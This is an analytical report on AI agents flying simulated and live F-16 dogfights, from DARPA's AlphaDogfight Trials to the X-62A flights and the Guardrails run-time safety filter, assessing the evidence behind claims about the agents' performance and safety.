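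Even so, Banger had to find these things on a display and interpret them while flying, whereas Falco received them as numbers. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the most difficult part of a dogfight is perceiving what the opponent is doing from tiny changes in the direction its wings are pulling. Falco did not have to do this, which seems to me the most serious objection to reading the score as a comparison of pilots. The Navy commander raises it too, and he expected that giving an agent data this good in a real fight would be a large job and was still some way off.

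The gun was also simpler than a real one. Pressman compared it to a laser beam, since an agent only had to hold its nose within a degree of the opponent and did not need to aim ahead. Bell admitted that having no trigger also spared Heron from training its agent on when to fire, for which useful examples are very rare. The Navy commander writes that a real forward-quarter gun attack would be a low-probability shot, in which the pilot has about three seconds to track, assess and shoot while also avoiding a collision.

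Both sides had the same simplified gun. The simplification matters least in a head-on pass, because an opponent flying straight at the shooter hardly moves across the sights, so the shooter barely has to aim ahead of it. But the trials measured how well each side could point an aircraft, not how often its shells would have hit.

Human pilots also learn not to take the shots that won the contest. The U.S. Air Force's training rules that summer, *AFI11-214* (2020), required aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart and banned gun attacks from more than 135 degrees of aspect inside 9,000 feet. The ban covers roughly the same 45 degrees either side of the nose as the Navy's. Banger told Aviation Week that such rules build habits, that he might not be comfortable flying so close to another aircraft or taking that shot, and that the AI exploited this. However, he was not strictly following the rules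 himself, and Javorsek said that both aircraft "were violating routinely".

Scharre replies that games have to be fair and wars don't, so a military would welcome an agent that can make shots its pilots can't. That is a good answer where the ban exists only to protect people in training, but a weaker one for the passes at 100 feet. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an opponent at very short range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. The simulator's rules, as Pope and colleagues describe them, include no penalty for debris or collisions.

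The scoring also counted a win with almost no health left as a complete win. An agent that accepts a merge at slightly better than even odds, as Bell said Falco would, does well in a tournament. But an air force that fought this way against an equal enemy would lose nearly as many aircraft as it shot down. None of this affected the match with Banger, who never hit Falco.

Of the simulation's omissions, only the lack of physical strain clearly helped the human. Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the 9 g turns of the last fight. A pilot in a real F-16 would have had to tense the legs and abdomen and control each breath to avoid blacking out. The Navy commander once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. Falco, which kept within the F-16's structural limits, would have felt no strain in a real one either. It is less clear which side the lack of danger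 helped. It may have made Banger bolder than he would be in the air, but he still had the caution that years of flying had taught him.

The headset probably hurt Banger's performance. GTRI, whose own agent came sixth, notes that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality and that the result might have been different in a setting they knew (GTRI 2020). Bell, who had every reason to defend the score, agreed that the set-up put Banger at a disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage is unknown because the match had no control. A few fights between Banger and another pilot in the same equipment would have shown whether he could win from a neutral start in a headset.

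Five fights is also a small sample. If the two sides had been evenly matched and every fight independent, the agent would have won 5-0 about 3 per cent of the time. An agent that won only 55 per cent of its fights would win 5-0 about 5 per cent of the time. Lockheed's sweep and the count of 15 shots to none make luck a much less likely explanation.

The larger gap in the evidence is that Heron's agent, Falco, fought only one human pilot, always from a neutral start, with one aircraft on each side and no missiles. The match gives no evidence about how Falco would have done against a human who started behind it. DefenseMirror's *AI Pilot Shoots Down Top F-16 Pilot in DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that DARPA intended to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada after the final, which would have been a chance to test more pilots.

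Finally, Banger could learn during the match and Falco could not, since the rules froze the agents for each event. Banger's longer survival can be read as the start of a successful adaptation. Scharre gives some reason to expect such adaptation. Human poker players found situations that the program Libratus handled poorly, and its developers had to repair it overnight. Agents trained on a game also tend to cope badly when its rules change even slightly. But Banger had watched Falco fight other agents beforehand, changed tactics and aimed at a known weakness, and he still didn't land a shot. He delayed defeat, but five rounds were too few to show whether he would eventually have found a way to win.

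Some claims about Falco's speed are exaggerated. Air & Space Forces Magazine credited it with adjusting on a "nanosecond level", but Heron had it change its commands only about ten times a second. Its clearer advantage was that it could aim very accurately throughout a fast pass.

### What DARPA and the pilots made of it

DARPA's people described the result differently. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes Justin Mock, one of DARPA's commentators, calling it "a giant leap", but also reports that DARPA officials thought AI had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat. In the speech that opened the final, David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, had already declared the tools ready for weapons designers to use, so he can't have based that judgment on the match.

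On the day, Javorsek told Pressman that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. DARPA's statement quotes him limiting the agent's superiority to "this limited environment". He would count the match a success if it had persuaded even a couple of pilots that the agent was making intelligent decisions. He estimated that a finished system would take about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-15 or F-16, and expected uncrewed aircraft to use it first.

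Seven months later, Javorsek (2021) made a bolder case in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, a set of slides for an industry conference. He wrote that the competition had proved AI better than humans "in aspects of air combat", which is fair if the aspect is pointing the aircraft. He also listed as "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to opponents who have it. The trials did not test this, because no pilot in them flew with AI assistance. The prediction may be right, but it needs other evidence.

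Banger told Aviation Week that it would show a lack of integrity to walk away saying he didn't trust the agent's fine control and its ability to get kills. He said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft alongside him in combat to take the head-on shots. In a call with reporters, he credited technology with thinking and reacting faster than a human "in a precise, pristine environment".

The Navy commander was impressed by the shooting, and he also thought an agent would waste less speed and height than a pilot, who has to keep checking the instruments to avoid turning too hard or not hard enough. He said he was ready to have AI in his cockpit, perhaps to help with firing weapons, but he did not expect it to put the current generation of pilots out of work.

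### The organisers' three questions

APL ran the contest to answer three questions. DeMay and colleagues answer yes to all three, but the evidence is stronger for some answers than for others.

The trials first tested whether software could learn to fight within visual range. By the second trial, after four months, the leading agents flew manoeuvres resembling those that pilots learn, and by the final most teams had agents that could fight from offensive, neutral and defensive positions. The agents' ability to learn this kind of fighting is the trials' best-supported finding, because the evidence comes from hundreds of fights and several independent teams rather than from the five fights against Banger. DeMay and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that agents could surpass human experts. Their conclusion is more exact, saying that the top teams could beat expert pilots "albeit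 with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information".

They also wanted to know whether DARPA could attract companies that don't normally work for the Pentagon, and whether those companies would bring new ideas. Heron, which had about 30 employees, beat Lockheed Martin, and PhysicsAI, another newcomer, reached the last four. According to Javorsek's slides, the big commercial AI companies did not take part, and the contest mostly applied existing methods. That makes the result more impressive in one way, because it suggests that a small team with ordinary tools could build an agent this good in under a year.

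The remaining question was whether a competition would speed up development. The teams competed for no prize money, and Heron's reward was Javorsek's old flight helmet with the company's logo on it. DeMay and colleagues believe the contest strongly motivated the teams, and that a conventional contract with one delivery at the end would probably have produced less. They ran the contest themselves and had no conventional contract to compare it with, but the pace of progress gives their view some support. In November 2019 the agents were crashing into the ground, and nine months later two of them had each beaten a weapons-school graduate without losing a fight.

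## How is a learned agent put in charge of a real fighter and kept within limits?

The 2020 agents had flown only in simulators, and The Washington Times (2024) noted that the one that beat a human pilot had not yet trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Before a learned policy could fly a real aircraft, ACE had to connect it to a fighter's flight controls and have something ready to take over before a bad command could do damage.

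### From the simulator to the jet

ACE first planned to work up to a full-size fighter through subscale aircraft and L-39 jets. In February 2021 Johns Hopkins APL hosted simulated fights in which two F-16s worked together against a third, with a missile as well as the gun. APL also put algorithms on its own subscale aircraft to reduce the risk of moving to the L-39.

DARPA then skipped the planned subscale phase. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE by then, said that going straight to the X-62A had saved a year or more. The subscale flights might not have taught the teams much about dogfighting in an F-16. According to Search, conclusions from simulated drones may not hold for fighters because the aircraft differ so much in speed and manoeuvrability. But small aircraft would have let the teams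 test their software in the air with nobody aboard.

The agents still went through several stages on the ground. *Search* describes a build-up that began with software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the agent's program controls a simulated aircraft. Next came hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the program runs on flight equipment while the aircraft's motion is simulated. This stage can expose faults in timing, data formats and processors, such as the rounding differences that changed the results of some of Lockheed's fights in 2020. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the same order, followed by supervised flight. ACE training could take years, although a joint Air Force and MIT team got a new type of neural network into the air within six months.

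In December 2022 four ACE teams (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL) flew different agents on the X-62A.

### An F-16 that imitates other aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16, the only one of its kind, and has flown since 1992. Its ability to imitate other aircraft lets a test pilot feel how a transport plane or a business jet would fly. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* (2023) reports that AFRL spent about $15 million on upgrading it. Mönch's *First Engagement of AI on a Tactical Aircraft* names the main parts of the upgrade:

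- The VISTA Simulation System (VSS), from the company Calspan, makes the aircraft behave like the one it is imitating.
- The Model Following Algorithm, from Lockheed Martin, improves the imitation. In general, such an algorithm calculates how the imitated aircraft would respond to an input, then moves the real aircraft's control surfaces to produce the same response.
- The System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), also from Lockheed Martin, runs the agents and connects them to the VSS.

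The X-62A simulates an F-16 even in tests of the F-16 itself. Chris Cotting, director of research at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense that this removes the small differences between individual F-16s.

During a test, an instructor pilot in the rear seat takes the aircraft to the right altitude and speed. Someone in the front seat loads the simulation, and the instructor engages it. The person in front then loads an agent from a tablet, and pressing a button gives the agent control. Computer-generated opponents can appear in the agent's data as if they were real. Before the mock dogfights began, the crew also switched between agents in flight to compare them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

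The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) wrote the ACE Distributed Operations Manager, the software that lets several companies' agents use the same aircraft. APL says that agents can't fly the X-62A without it. APL also built the simulated weapons and put training rules and safety protocols in place. In the fights against a crewed F-16, both aircraft carried Cubic Defense equipment that supplied precise position data (Daigle, 2024). According to Search, the opponent's state takes fewer than 100 numbers to describe, whereas real sensors could produce megabits of data every second.

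### Which commands does the agent give?

Published accounts differ on what goes into the X-62A's flight controls, mainly because they describe different tests.

| Test | Who or what gave the commands | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 (simulator) | Agent | Stick, rudder and throttle |
| ACE flights on the X-62A | Agent | Stick, rudder and throttle |
| Guardrails flights, September 2024 | Human pilot, with a safety filter | Roll rate and load factor |
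| "Have Leash", a hypothetical test analysed in 2022 | Agent, with a safety filter | Pitch, roll, yaw and speed |

Search is the source for the ACE flights. The roll-rate and load-factor commands belong to Guardrails, a safety filter that monitors a pilot's commands and changes them near a limit. Load factor is lift divided by the aircraft's weight, which the pilot feels as g.

The two sets of commands are similar. In an F-16, moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate from the flight computer, and pulling it back mainly commands more g. Guardrails works with these commands directly. In its flights, the pilot's stick commanded a roll rate and a pitch rate, and the software converted the pitch rate to a load factor for the filter. SACS then converted the result back to a pitch rate, and lower layers of software calculated how far to move each control surface. The filter did not change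 the throttle.

An agent that moves the control surfaces directly needs a simulator that accurately models how the air acts on each surface. If the agent commands a roll rate instead, the simulator can be less detailed, because a flight control system that engineers already understand can do much of the work of moving the surfaces.

### Closing the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the real aircraft. The real aircraft may respond a little later or more weakly than the simulated one, or its data may contain errors that were absent from the policy's training. After the flights of December 2022, Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. He did not say what the differences were.

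The X-62A's design probably reduced the gap between simulation and flight. If the aircraft is following a model of an F-16, it should behave more like the simulated F-16 than an ordinary jet would. The precise position data also helped because it resembled what the agents had received in training. That advantage would disappear against an enemy that does not broadcast its position.

ACE also changed its software quickly. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* says that the AI was retrained daily, but the work it describes is engineers updating the flight control laws overnight. A neural network stores what it learns in numerical weights, so the number of changed lines probably reflects the software around the agents more than the agents themselves.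 The count also doesn't show how much of the work went into closing the gap.

The Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin tested a more systematic approach in 2025, in a project called Have Remy, whose agents learned to evade simulated missiles. Engineers trained dozens of agents with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions between training runs so that the policy can't depend on one version of the aircraft. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the team hoped real conditions would fall among these variations. The best agents moved from simple simulators to more accurate ones, and at least five were then tested in about half a dozen flights in the autumn.

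Once in the air, the crew chose an agent and a scenario on the tablet. They took the controls back when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Most manoeuvres were what the pilots expected. In one case, to go left, the agent banked right and pushed the nose down, an outside turn that lifted the crew out of their seats.

Wang and two other participants said the method had worked. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points (separately planned trials) and "robust sim-to-real transfer", but gives no measurement of how far the flown paths differed from the simulated ones. Lockheed also says its engineers could use the simulator to recreate what an agent had done in flight, then correct and test the agent within hours. This is evidence that the simulator closely matched the aircraft, but it comes from the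 company that built both the simulator and the agents.

A seemingly harmless choice of input can widen the gap between simulation and real flight. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy that steered an aircraft much smaller than a fighter into a target. One of its inputs was the time since the engagement began. In real flights the policy ran continuously while a person switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so this time soon grew far beyond any value in training, and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input, which had not helped the policy anyway. They also varied the simulated aircraft's properties by up to 30 per cent in training, which made the policy more robust to errors in the flight model.

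The X-62A has the same kind of hand-over, since its agents also take control partway through a flight. Varying the aircraft's properties would not have solved the timer problem, because the fault was in how people switched the policy on.

### Who or what can override the agent?

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a separate monitor that corrects or overrides a controller when it is about to break a safety limit. Engineers use it where they can't show in advance that the controller is safe. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) warn in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* that conventional testing of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours, citing a study of self-driving cars. RTA reduces this work because engineers mainly have to show that the monitor works.

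The safety pilot, the X-62A's last layer of protection, can switch off the simulation and the agent at any moment, returning the jet to normal F-16 controls. Breaking Defense reported in January 2023 that only three people were qualified for the job.

The VSS also disengages automatically if the aircraft goes outside set limits. Hobbs and colleagues list variables such a monitor may check, including airspeed, roll rate, load factor, angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The limits are set inside what the aircraft can do, so the safety pilot has room to recover. Slides on an older version of the system, USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, give load limits of +6.8 and −2.44 g. Banger and Heron's agent were turning at 9 g in their last simulated fight, so an agent trained to fly that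 hard would need retraining or would keep triggering a disengagement under such limits.

Ordinary F-16s have an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that works in much the same way. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in F-16s, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness.

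Both automatic systems switch completely from one controller to another. That is suitable for an emergency, but less so for a dogfight, where an agent may need to stay near the hard deck for some time. A system that took the controls away each time would end the fight. Filters instead change a command only as much as safety requires. The filter that Hobbs and colleagues studied looks for the safe command closest to the one the agent wanted:

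choose u to minimise ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every limit i

Here u_des is the agent's command, x is the aircraft's state, and each BCᵢ is a barrier constraint, which lets the aircraft approach a limit but requires it to slow its approach as it gets closer. If the agent's command satisfies every constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) used a filter of this type to keep a simulated aircraft away from other aircraft and inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. The mathematics assumed that the aircraft could carry out any command. The filter was tuned so that its commands stayed reasonable in simulation, but the paper left a formal treatment of control limits to future work. An F-16 can pull only a limited number of g, so a correction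 that needs more will fail.

### Guardrails

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter, flown on the X-62A, that checks in advance that the aircraft can still return to a safe condition. The filter uses a simplified model of the aircraft's motion, a function h that is positive inside the limits and negative outside them, and a backup manoeuvre that brings the aircraft back to safety.

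Being inside the limits is not enough to be safe. An aircraft 500 feet above a floor may already be descending too fast to stop. Guardrails therefore uses a smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup manoeuvre would work. In each state, the filter predicts what would happen if the backup began immediately, and finds the smallest margin along the way:

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), the lowest value of h(φ(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

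- x is the aircraft's present state: its position, altitude, angles, roll rate and load factor.
- φ(θ, x) is its predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre.
- T is how far ahead the filter looks.
- h_b is positive once the aircraft has finished the backup safely.

If h_I is zero or more, the aircraft can still escape.

**An aircraft diving towards a floor.** Suppose it is descending at 400 feet per second and the backup is a pull-up that accelerates it upwards at a net 4 g, or about 129 feet per second squared. For simplicity, treat the pull as vertical and immediate. The height lost before the descent stops is

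v² / 2a = 400² / (2 × 129) ≈ 620 feet

The pull-up, which lasts about three seconds, must therefore begin at least 620 feet above the floor. At twice the rate of descent, it would need four times the height, nearly 2,500 feet. A half-second delay before the g built up would use another 200 feet. The wings have to produce about 5 g for a net upward acceleration of 4 g, because gravity cancels 1 g. A pilot limited to 4 g in total would therefore need about 830 feet.

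Starting the whole pull-up at the last moment would be abrupt, so Guardrails blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × the pilot's or agent's command + λ × the backup command

λ = e^(−β × max(0, h_I))

The blending weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, leaving the pilot or agent in control. It rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup takes over completely. The constant β determines how early it rises. Suppose the designers choose β so that λ is one half at a margin of 500 feet. If the aircraft in the example is 1,000 feet above the floor, its margin is the 380 feet that would remain after a pull-up, and λ is about 0.59. If the pilot is holding 1 g and the backup commands 5 g, the aircraft would pull roughly 3.4 g. The filter therefore pulls up hard well above the height at which a pull-up becomes necessary.

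For the flights, Singletary and colleagues chose a level 180-degree turn as the backup, because it takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude. In a steady level turn at bank angle φ*, the load factor is 1 / cos φ* and the radius is V² / (g tan φ*). An aircraft flying at 800 feet per second and banked at 60 degrees pulls 2 g and turns in a radius of about 11,500 feet. At 75 degrees it pulls 3.9 g and the radius is about 5,300 feet. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence needs at least one turn radius of room, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

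### The flights of September 2024

The Test Pilot School flew Guardrails, a control-barrier-function filter, on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot gave the commands throughout and tried to break the limits. The filter passed all 14 test points over five flights. Singletary and colleagues call these the first flights of such a filter on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

In the load test, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled back hard and commanded much more than 4 g. The filter capped the command, but the measured load still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. Adding a margin to the cap could prevent this.

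The altitude test had a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the filter never took full control from the pilot (λ stayed below 1). When the pilot pushed against a limit, the aircraft bounced mildly. As the filter moved it away from the limit, the pilot's commands regained influence and brought it back. A steeper blending function would reduce the bouncing by taking more authority from the pilot. The filter also began acting further from the floor than necessary.

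In the geofence test, the filter turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary, but the filter held λ near 1 and kept the aircraft on course. Other tests combined the geofence with the altitude and load limits. In one, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits over ten minutes.

These flights are good evidence that a blending filter can restrain a determined human pilot in a real jet, but less direct evidence that it can restrain a learned agent in a dogfight. The proof covers almost any sequence of commands, so in principle it applies to an agent as well as a pilot. But it treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and leaves speed uncontrolled. The backup turn also assumes that the aircraft starts upright, and fighters often fly upside down. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, which would be a serious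 handicap in a fight. Guardrails did not protect against collisions with other aircraft. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding that protection, as well as limits on angle of attack and pitch to prevent the speed losses.

An agent trained without the filter may also respond badly to it. When the aircraft stops following its commands near a limit, the agent may issue new ones that make little sense. Training with the filter on should help, though the agent could then learn to rely on it. Hobbs and colleagues planned to test agents trained both ways.

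### What could still go wrong

Hobbs and colleagues analysed the hazards of putting a neural network in control before anyone had built the system. In their hypothetical test, Have Leash, the network would fly the X-62A or a converted Learjet into formation with a crewed aircraft. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence. The automatic disengagement limits and a safety pilot would provide further protection.

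The analysts used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous interactions between parts as well as broken parts. They start with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the conditions that could lead to them. They then ask how each command or piece of information passing between people and machines could cause harm. It might be sent when it shouldn't be, fail to arrive, come too early or too late, or last too long or end too soon. They then write a safety requirement for each danger.

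The analysis found problems that testing a filter alone might miss. If the crew engages the system too close to the boundary, no correction may be able to save the aircraft, so the software must check the starting position first. The filter also needs accurate reports of the other aircraft's position, so each aircraft should check that the reported values are plausible, and the wingman's system must tolerate short delays. A filter that fails should alert the pilot and hand over control.

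If the filter acts too close to the VSS's limits, the VSS will keep ending the test before the filter can take effect. Hobbs and colleagues left open how large the buffer between the filter's limits and the VSS's should be, and how often the filter could acceptably miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily.

They also separated hard limits from soft ones. One soft limit is that a wingman within 500 feet should normally keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail. An agent can learn to respect this through its reward, but the filter would not enforce it, and the safety pilot would decide whether a violation mattered. The pilot therefore has to know which rules the filter covers. According to Breaking Defense, ACE teams also combined learned behaviour with separate safeguards by writing safety algorithms for the agents.

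Have Leash is an easier case than a dogfight. Its two aircraft would fly by day in good weather, with no opponent, and the leader would follow a planned route. A collision filter can predict such a leader fairly well, whereas an opponent in a dogfight tries to be unpredictable.

### Limits set by the operator

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" on the X-62A in a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the rules were meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. The school also put an agent from an outside developer on the aircraft. Kohler does not report which limits the rules covered or how often they intervened, so the account does not show how well they worked.

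Other aircraft will not have all of the X-62A's layers. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced flights by an agent in a standard F-16 fitted with the VENOM kit, which leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA calls this human on the loop, meaning that a person supervises and can intervene but need not approve each action. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard to use such a switch, so it has to rely more on the automatic layers and any link to people on the ground. The Air Force relied on a "multi-layer safety framework" in an earlier flight of an XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet flown by an agent (U.S. Air Force, *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*).

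A filter can enforce any limit that engineers can write as a function of quantities the aircraft measures. Limits on altitude, airspace and g-load are straightforward. A minimum distance from another aircraft is harder because it also depends on that aircraft's movements. Engineers could write some weapons rules this way too, such as a ban on firing outside a certain area.

Whether an attack is warranted depends on who is in the other aircraft, what they are doing and what orders apply. The Guardrails model describes only the jet itself, with eight numbers: three angles, its position north and east, its altitude, its roll rate and its load factor. An agent could shoot down a friendly aircraft without bringing any of these numbers near a limit.

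## What did the X-62A flights of 2022 to 2024 show?

The safety layers on the X-62A let the US Air Force Test Pilot School fly learned agents in practice dogfights, which are dangerous even with human pilots in both aircraft. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most public information about the flights comes from the people who ran them, who released dates, distances and numbers of flights but kept the scores secret.

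### The flight record

| Period | Flights | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 December 2022 | 12, some of them for a separate programme on long-range combat | Simulated aircraft |
| April 2023 | Number unknown | No crewed aircraft |
| September 2023 | Two weeks of flying, which brought ACE's total to 21 flights | A crewed F-16 |
| September 2023 to May 2024 | About two dozen more | A crewed F-16, as far as is known |
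| 2 May 2024 | One, with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard | A crewed F-16 |

Two programmes shared the aircraft in December 2022. ACE's agents fought at close range against simulated opponents controlled by other AI agents. Agents from AFRL's Autonomous Air Combat Operations programme fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range. AFRL says that engineers could swap one programme's software for the other's in minutes, and that both sets of agents stayed inside the boundaries of the real airspace while they manoeuvred. DARPA says ACE ran many test points on each flight, with different starting conditions, opponents and simulated weapons. Trimble, in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, reports that the tests lasted 17 hours. That probably means time in the air, because DARPA says the flights took several days.

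The total of 21 flights covers December 2022 to September 2023. It is unclear whether this includes all 12 December flights, since some of them served the other programme. If it does, April and September together account for only nine. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfights with a crewed aircraft began, but the official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), includes the dogfights in the 21, as does Defense News.

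The 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software average nearly 5,000 per flight. Valpiani told reporters that engineers could load changes while the aircraft waited beside the runway, ready to take off, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Such quick changes help development, but they mean that the 21 flights did not all test the same finished system. A good result in December is therefore weaker evidence about the software that flew in September than it would be if the software had not changed.

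The fights against a crewed F-16 began cautiously, with the X-62A defending. This generally carries less risk of collision because a defender is not pointing at the other aircraft. The X-62A then attacked, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. Defense News reports that some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage. Students at the Test Pilot School had a large part in designing the tests.

Kohler says the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet "at 1,200 miles per hour". This is almost certainly the speed at which they approached each other, although Defense News gives it as the speed of the jets and Air & Space Forces Magazine has them flying at Mach 2. Fighters don't dogfight at Mach 2, and two aircraft flying head-on at 600 miles per hour each close at 1,200. At that rate they cover 2,000 feet in just over a second. A safety pilot who waited to see whether the agent would turn away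 would have had almost no time to act, so much of their safety depended on the distance between the aircraft.

### Who was aboard, and did they take over?

The X-62A carried safety pilots on every flight. Defense News and Defense One both report that two people were in the cockpit during the September fights, where they monitored the systems and switched between agents. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron, ACE's programme manager, said the same of the earlier flights.

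The officials' statement covers only what the pilots did. Officials have not said how often the X-62A's automatic limits ended a fight or its safety software changed an agent's command. An agent could therefore have needed many such interventions in September without a pilot touching the switch.

Twenty-one flights are also too few to show that failures are rare. If a pilot had to take over on one flight in ten on average, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance of completing 21 flights without an intervention. The evidence is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because each flight included several separate trials. But the fights against a crewed aircraft, the hardest cases, made up only part of the total.

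The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) quotes a speaker in a DARPA video saying that there were "no violations of the training rules" during the campaign. The agents in the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials had no such rules, and Heron's agent won with close head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force's ordinary training rules ban. If the X-62A flew under those rules, its agents had to avoid that tactic.

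The claim probably rests on recorded data. Engineers at Johns Hopkins APL monitored the rules in software while preparing for Kendall's flight in 2024. Officials have not released the data, so outsiders can't tell how close the agents came to breaking a rule, or whether their training or other software kept them from doing so.

Valpiani said that some of the agents' behaviour was not what the team had expected, and Hefron again reported gaps between simulation and flight. Neither gave an example.

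### Kendall's flight

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024 with a safety pilot behind him. The Air Force let reporters from the Associated Press and NBC watch after they agreed to publish nothing until the flight was over. Tara Copp of the Associated Press reported in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (2024) that the aircraft flew for about an hour, reaching more than 550 miles an hour and 5 g. It flew nearly nose to nose with a crewed F-16, and the two came within 1,000 feet of each other, half the closest distance flown in September 2023.

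Kendall said that he sat through ten or a dozen set-ups with three versions of the agent and started the automation each time with a button on his stick. The agent then manoeuvred for a shot with a simulated short-range missile or gun. Hatch and Kozaitis (2024) write in *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight. They presumably mean that nobody took over from the agent, since Kendall's own account has him pressing a button on his stick.

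After landing, Kendall told Copp that he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He also said that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. His flight did not test such a decision, because the agent faced a single, already identified opponent and the aircraft carried no real weapons. Kendall's opinion also goes beyond ACE's design as DARPA describes it, in which a person may choose the targets and weapons while the software handles the manoeuvring. Less than a week later, he told a conference in Washington that the technology was "not quite ready yet" (DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024)).

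### How well did the agents fight?

Kendall made the most specific public statement about results. He called the contest "roughly an even fight" against a very good pilot with two or three thousand flying hours, and thought the agent would have done better against someone less experienced. He saw the contest firsthand as a passenger, but he was also in charge of the Air Force's plan to buy more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft.

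His sample was also small. If the agent won six of 12 fights, the usual statistical methods would put its true win rate anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths, even if the fights were all alike. The actual fights differed in the version of the agent, of which there were three, and in their starting conditions.

Other statements are harder to use as evidence. Valpiani told reporters in April 2024 that the agents "performed well in general". Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that he and Hefron declined to give a win-loss ratio, citing national security. Copp reports that some versions were already beating human pilots in the air, but gives no number and names no source. That claim is compatible with Kendall's verdict, since the agents could break even overall while the best of them won.

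Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, which had bought Heron and supplied agents to ACE, told The War Zone in April 2024 that "we win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot". He did not say who the opponents were or whether the fights took place in the air. The figure is very hard to reconcile with an even fight on the X-62A a few weeks later, unless it refers to simulation or to a far better agent than the ones Kendall saw. For these reasons, and because Shield AI sells the software, the figure is poor evidence about live dogfights.

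Taken at face value, Kendall's verdict suggests that the agents' lead over human pilots shrank outside the simulator. Banger, a similarly experienced pilot, never landed a shot in 2020, and Hefron said that agents in ACE's simulations had consistently beaten human pilots. Those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft. Engineers added them before the live flights. Other changes favoured the pilot, who sat in a real cockpit, could look at the opponent directly, and probably did not have to face head-on gun attacks.

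The agents may also have had to fly more gently. Having a passenger aboard may have limited turns to 5 g on Kendall's flight, compared with 9 g in Banger's last fight. The agents, aircraft and pilots also differed, so no one can say which change mattered most.

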